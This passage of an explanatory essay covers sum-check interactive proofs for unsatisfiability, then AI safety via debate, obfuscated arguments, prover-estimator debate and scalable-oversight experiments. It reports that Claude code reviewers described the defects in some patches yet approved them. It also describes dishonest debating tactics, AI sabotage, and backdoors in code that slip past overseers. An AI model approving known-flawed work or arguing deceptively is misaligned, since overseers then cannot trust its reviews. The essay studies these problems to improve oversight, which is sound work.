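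Φ(x, y) = (x + y)(x + 1 − y)(1 − x + y)(2 − x − y)

If an assignment of zeros and ones breaks a clause, the factor for that clause is 0, so the product Φ is also 0. If the assignment satisfies every clause, Φ is positive. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when the values of Φ for all assignments add up to 0. Adding them one by one would take as long as checking the full truth table, so the verifier needs another way to check the total.

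Both sides first agree on a prime number q and from then on keep only remainders after division by q. The prime has to be larger than the sum could ever be, so that a positive sum can't turn into 0. Here the sum can't exceed 64, so q = 1,009 is large enough, and the exchange might go like this:

1. The prover adds up Φ over both values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result: P(x) = 2x⁴ − 4x³ − 2x² + 4x.
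2. The verifier checks that P(0) + P(1) = 0, as the prover claims. It then picks a random value for x, say 3, and computes P(3) = 48.
3. The prover must now show that Φ(3, 0) + Φ(3, 1) = 48. It sends Φ(3, y) written out as Q(y) = y⁴ − 2y³ − 13y² + 14y + 24.
4. The verifier checks that Q(0) + Q(1) = 24 + 24 = 48. It picks a random value for y, say 5, and computes Q(5) = 144.
5. The verifier puts x = 3 and y = 5 into Φ itself and gets 8 × (−1) × 3 × (−6) = 144. The values match, so it accepts.

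The verifier can detect a lie because the polynomial also has values at numbers that are not truth values, such as 3 and 5. Suppose the fourth clause is missing. Setting x and y to true then satisfies the formula, and the sum is 2. The correct polynomial for the first step is x(x + 1)(3 − 2x), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, so sending it would contradict the prover's claim that the sum is 0. The prover has to send a false polynomial instead, such as one that is always 0. But two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points. Unless the verifier picks one of those points from the 1,009 possible numbers, the prover has to defend another false claim, this time about y alone. At most three of the verifier's choices in that second step let the lie pass, because the verifier then computes the final value itself. The lie therefore succeeds with a probability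 of at most 6/1,009, or about 0.6%.

For n variables and m clauses, the error probability is at most nm/q. With 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals each, Katz's rule for choosing the prime q gives at least 221 digits, so the error probability is below 10^−216. The prover sends 100 polynomials with up to 401 coefficients each, less than 4 MB in total.

The trusted base now includes the random numbers. A prover that knew the verifier would pick 3 could send a false polynomial with the right value at 3. A recording of the exchange proves nothing to a third party, who can't tell whether the two sides arranged the numbers beforehand. Each new user therefore has to question the prover again, instead of rechecking an existing proof as they could with DRAT.

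### A fast verifier and a very slow prover

Before this protocol, theorists generally believed that interaction added little to what ordinary short proofs can do, according to *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992). The paper's own protocol verified the value of a permanent, the quantity in the VP ≠ VNP result. László Babai, Fortnow and Adi Shamir found versions for formulas. *Lecture Notes 22* dates the protocol for the permanent to 13 December 1989 and Shamir's more general theorem to 26 December.

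Shamir's theorem states that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a prover can convince a fast verifier of every "yes" through interaction. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a PSPACE question gives another PSPACE question, so a prover can also convince the verifier of every "no". Short certificates for every unsatisfiable formula would require NP = coNP, but interactive proofs of unsatisfiability exist either way.

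The theorem limits only the verifier's work. With 100 variables, a prover that follows the protocol directly has to add up 2^99 values of Φ for each value of x it considers in the first step. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that a fast prover for unsatisfiability would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which is widely believed to be impossible. For questions that are already tractable, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed proofs in *Delegating Computation* in which the prover is fast too, so a client can check a server's work much faster than it could repeat it.

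The protocol also works only if both sides can write the question as a formula, and that formula must express what the user meant.

### Making the protocol practical

Interactive proofs went unused for decades. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the textbook provers, which list every assignment even when the formula is easy. The paper's prover uses binary decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a series of yes-or-no questions about its variables and store identical parts only once. The intermediate steps in building such a diagram correspond exactly to the polynomials that the prover needs, so a solver based on these diagrams can answer the verifier's questions with little extra work.

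The tool blic solved 96 of 172 unsatisfiable formulas with quantifiers, with a limit of ten minutes per formula. The best of three established solvers solved 98 but produced no certificates. Certification took about 2.8 times as long as building the diagrams, and the error probability never exceeded one in 800 million. Running the verifier twice squares that probability.

The researchers also compared blic with PGBDDQ, a solver that uses the same kind of diagram but writes a conventional proof. These are results for unsatisfiable formulas about a domino game:

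| Size of game | Solving and certifying, blic | Solving and certifying, PGBDDQ | Data sent, blic | Proof size, PGBDDQ | Checking, blic | Checking, PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s | 3.7 s | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.8 s |
| 20 | 0.53 s | 83 s | 11.6 MiB | 199 MiB | 0.06 s | 79 s |
| 40 | 25 s | 4,827 s | 133 MiB | 7,468 MiB | 0.99 s | 5,464 s |

PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, a slow language. That accounts for part of the difference, but it probably doesn't explain why checking the largest proof took 5,500 times as long.

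Modern SAT solvers don't use such diagrams, so Czerner and colleagues designed a protocol for Davis–Putnam, a resolution method from the 1960s that eliminates one variable after another. Their tool solved 79 of 108 hard formulas. In total, interactive checking took about one ten-thousandth of the time that DRAT-trim needed to check the corresponding proofs. The verifier has only about 100 lines of code. But Davis–Putnam is several orders of magnitude slower than current solvers, so the researchers see no practical use for the protocol in SAT solving yet. In November 2026, Czerner, Krauss and colleagues presented a protocol for resolution refutations in general, which uses several provers.

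### An opponent who needs only one flaw

Claims such as "this patch has no bug" rarely come with a formula. For questions that only human judgement can settle, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. say has to be tested for each setting.

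In a debate about whether code is free of flaws, the opponent wins by showing a single flaw, so the judge only has to assess the flaw the opponent names, not the whole claim that there are none. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a debate might go. The opponent says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a library, and the author quotes the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

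As in sum-check, each round of debate replaces a large claim with a smaller one, and a debater who lied at the start has to keep lying until the claim is small enough for the judge to check. In debate, an opponent chooses where to look, whereas in sum-check the choice is random. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect players and a fast judge, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs can settle. Real players are not perfect, so a judge who hears no convincing objection has to ask how good the opponent was.

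### What an opponent's silence is worth

If an opponent seldom finds flaws, its failure to find any is little evidence that none exist. Even a capable opponent may miss the same flaws as the author. Suppose an AI writes 100 programs, of which 30 are flawed, then reviews them and repairs the 20 flawed programs it recognises. A copy of the same model may overlook exactly the ten that remain, in which case a program it doesn't object to still has a 10% chance of being flawed. A different opponent that found half of the remaining flaws would object to five programs, and only five of the other 95, about 5%, would be flawed.

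The opponent also needs an incentive to look for flaws and report them. The Claude code reviewers often described the defect that made a patch wrong but approved the patch anyway. An opponent rewarded for winning would have had a strong incentive to object to those defects. It would also have an incentive to invent flaws, so the judge must be able to recognise false objections.

A reward helps only if training has produced a strong and willing opponent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show about an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The AI must have become good at debate, which requires guarantees that training explored enough of the possible strategies. Being good at debate must imply that the AI is mostly honest, the AI must stay honest after deployment, and the setting must tolerate some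 errors. The last condition is hard to meet for a claim such as "this code contains no backdoor", where one wrong answer may cause a disaster.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters who follow the rules can disclose unwanted information through the transcript.

### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many of them about physics problems, and describes remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To counter this in a debate between AIs, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued, and point out any inconsistency.

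They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step contains the error. A dishonest debater can often build such an argument by adding one plausible sub-claim after another without knowing which are true.

In the clearest example, the claim that no solution exists is false. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. A fast test shows that she is wrong, but finding the factors may take more time than either Alice or her opponent, Bob, has. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which. If he picks an interval that contains no factor, Alice divides that one too, and every smaller claim the judge examines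 is true.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, because the fast test has a much simpler proof. But in the physics debates, they couldn't tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An honest argument can also be so long that nobody can rule out a mistake, and a single mistake would ruin it.

A failed search for flaws in an argument is good evidence for it if the argument is short enough that random checks would probably find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain valid unless it has many. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the judge checks 100 at random. If one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion false, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 1,000 steps are wrong, the judge would miss them all less than once in 30,000 attempts. An argument that a program has no flaw usually fails if a single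 step is wrong.

Limits on the debaters' computing power restrict what debate can add when no short proof exists. The PSPACE result assumes that this power is unlimited. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters are limited to fast computation, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that have a short proof which a fast randomised checker could verify.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

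One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. In the protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), an honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of the argument that people can judge may be too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

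Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the argument short by changing what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one the judge can check. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she didn't.

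Suppose Alice has divided the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten intervals. Bob answers that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% probability, even though he is certain that one of them is false. If Alice can't locate the factor, she can only pick an interval at random. Say she objects that 90% is too low for that interval. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer profits from an error that neither side can find.

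Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to any dishonest prover while using comparable computing power. "Comparable" is a loose description, because the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method of constructing one requires the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

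An honest prover can win only if two more assumptions hold: the prover can answer every sub-claim it introduces, and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where the number ρ measures how much the errors can grow. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4.

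The obvious argument for a negative claim is much less stable. If "no flaw" means that each of ten parts is sound, one bad part makes the conclusion false. When exactly one part, chosen at random, is bad, each sub-claim has a 10% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ = 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Six rounds with ten sub-claims each cover a million small claims. With ρ = 4, about 4,000 debates might be enough, but ρ = 10 would take about a million, which is no better than checking small claims at random.

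An honest prover therefore needs overlapping evidence. In the code example, Alice must provide enough tests that the conclusion still holds even if Bob doubts any one of them. If her only argument is fragile, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Mathematical arguments often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical claims and leaving less precise claims to debate.

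Under the guarantee, training also rewards correct answers only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about the one answer a user cares about. An early version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three researchers who are now coauthors found and fixed the error.

### Experiments with judges and critics

Early experiments mostly tested whether debate helps a judge choose between answers. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without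 it. The debaters could quote the story as concrete evidence for an answer, but such evidence is often unavailable for a claim that something is absent.

Critic models address the problem of missed flaws more directly. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, partly on bugs that people had inserted on purpose. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist.

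*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) suggests that the success of oversight depends heavily on the strength of the opponent. The paper modelled chains of AI overseers, each checking a stronger model. When the final model was 400 points stronger than the first overseer on the Elo scale used in chess, it estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when the task was to find a backdoor hidden in code.

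A separate problem is that a judge may reject a real flaw because the opponent presented it badly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a set-up that can separate the effect of the presentation from that of the evidence. Its instructions to the debating model fix the evidence, conclusion and degree of certainty of each turn, while a separate plan controls only the style in which the turn connects the facts to the conclusion. If the judge's verdict then changes with the style, the change can't be due to the evidence.
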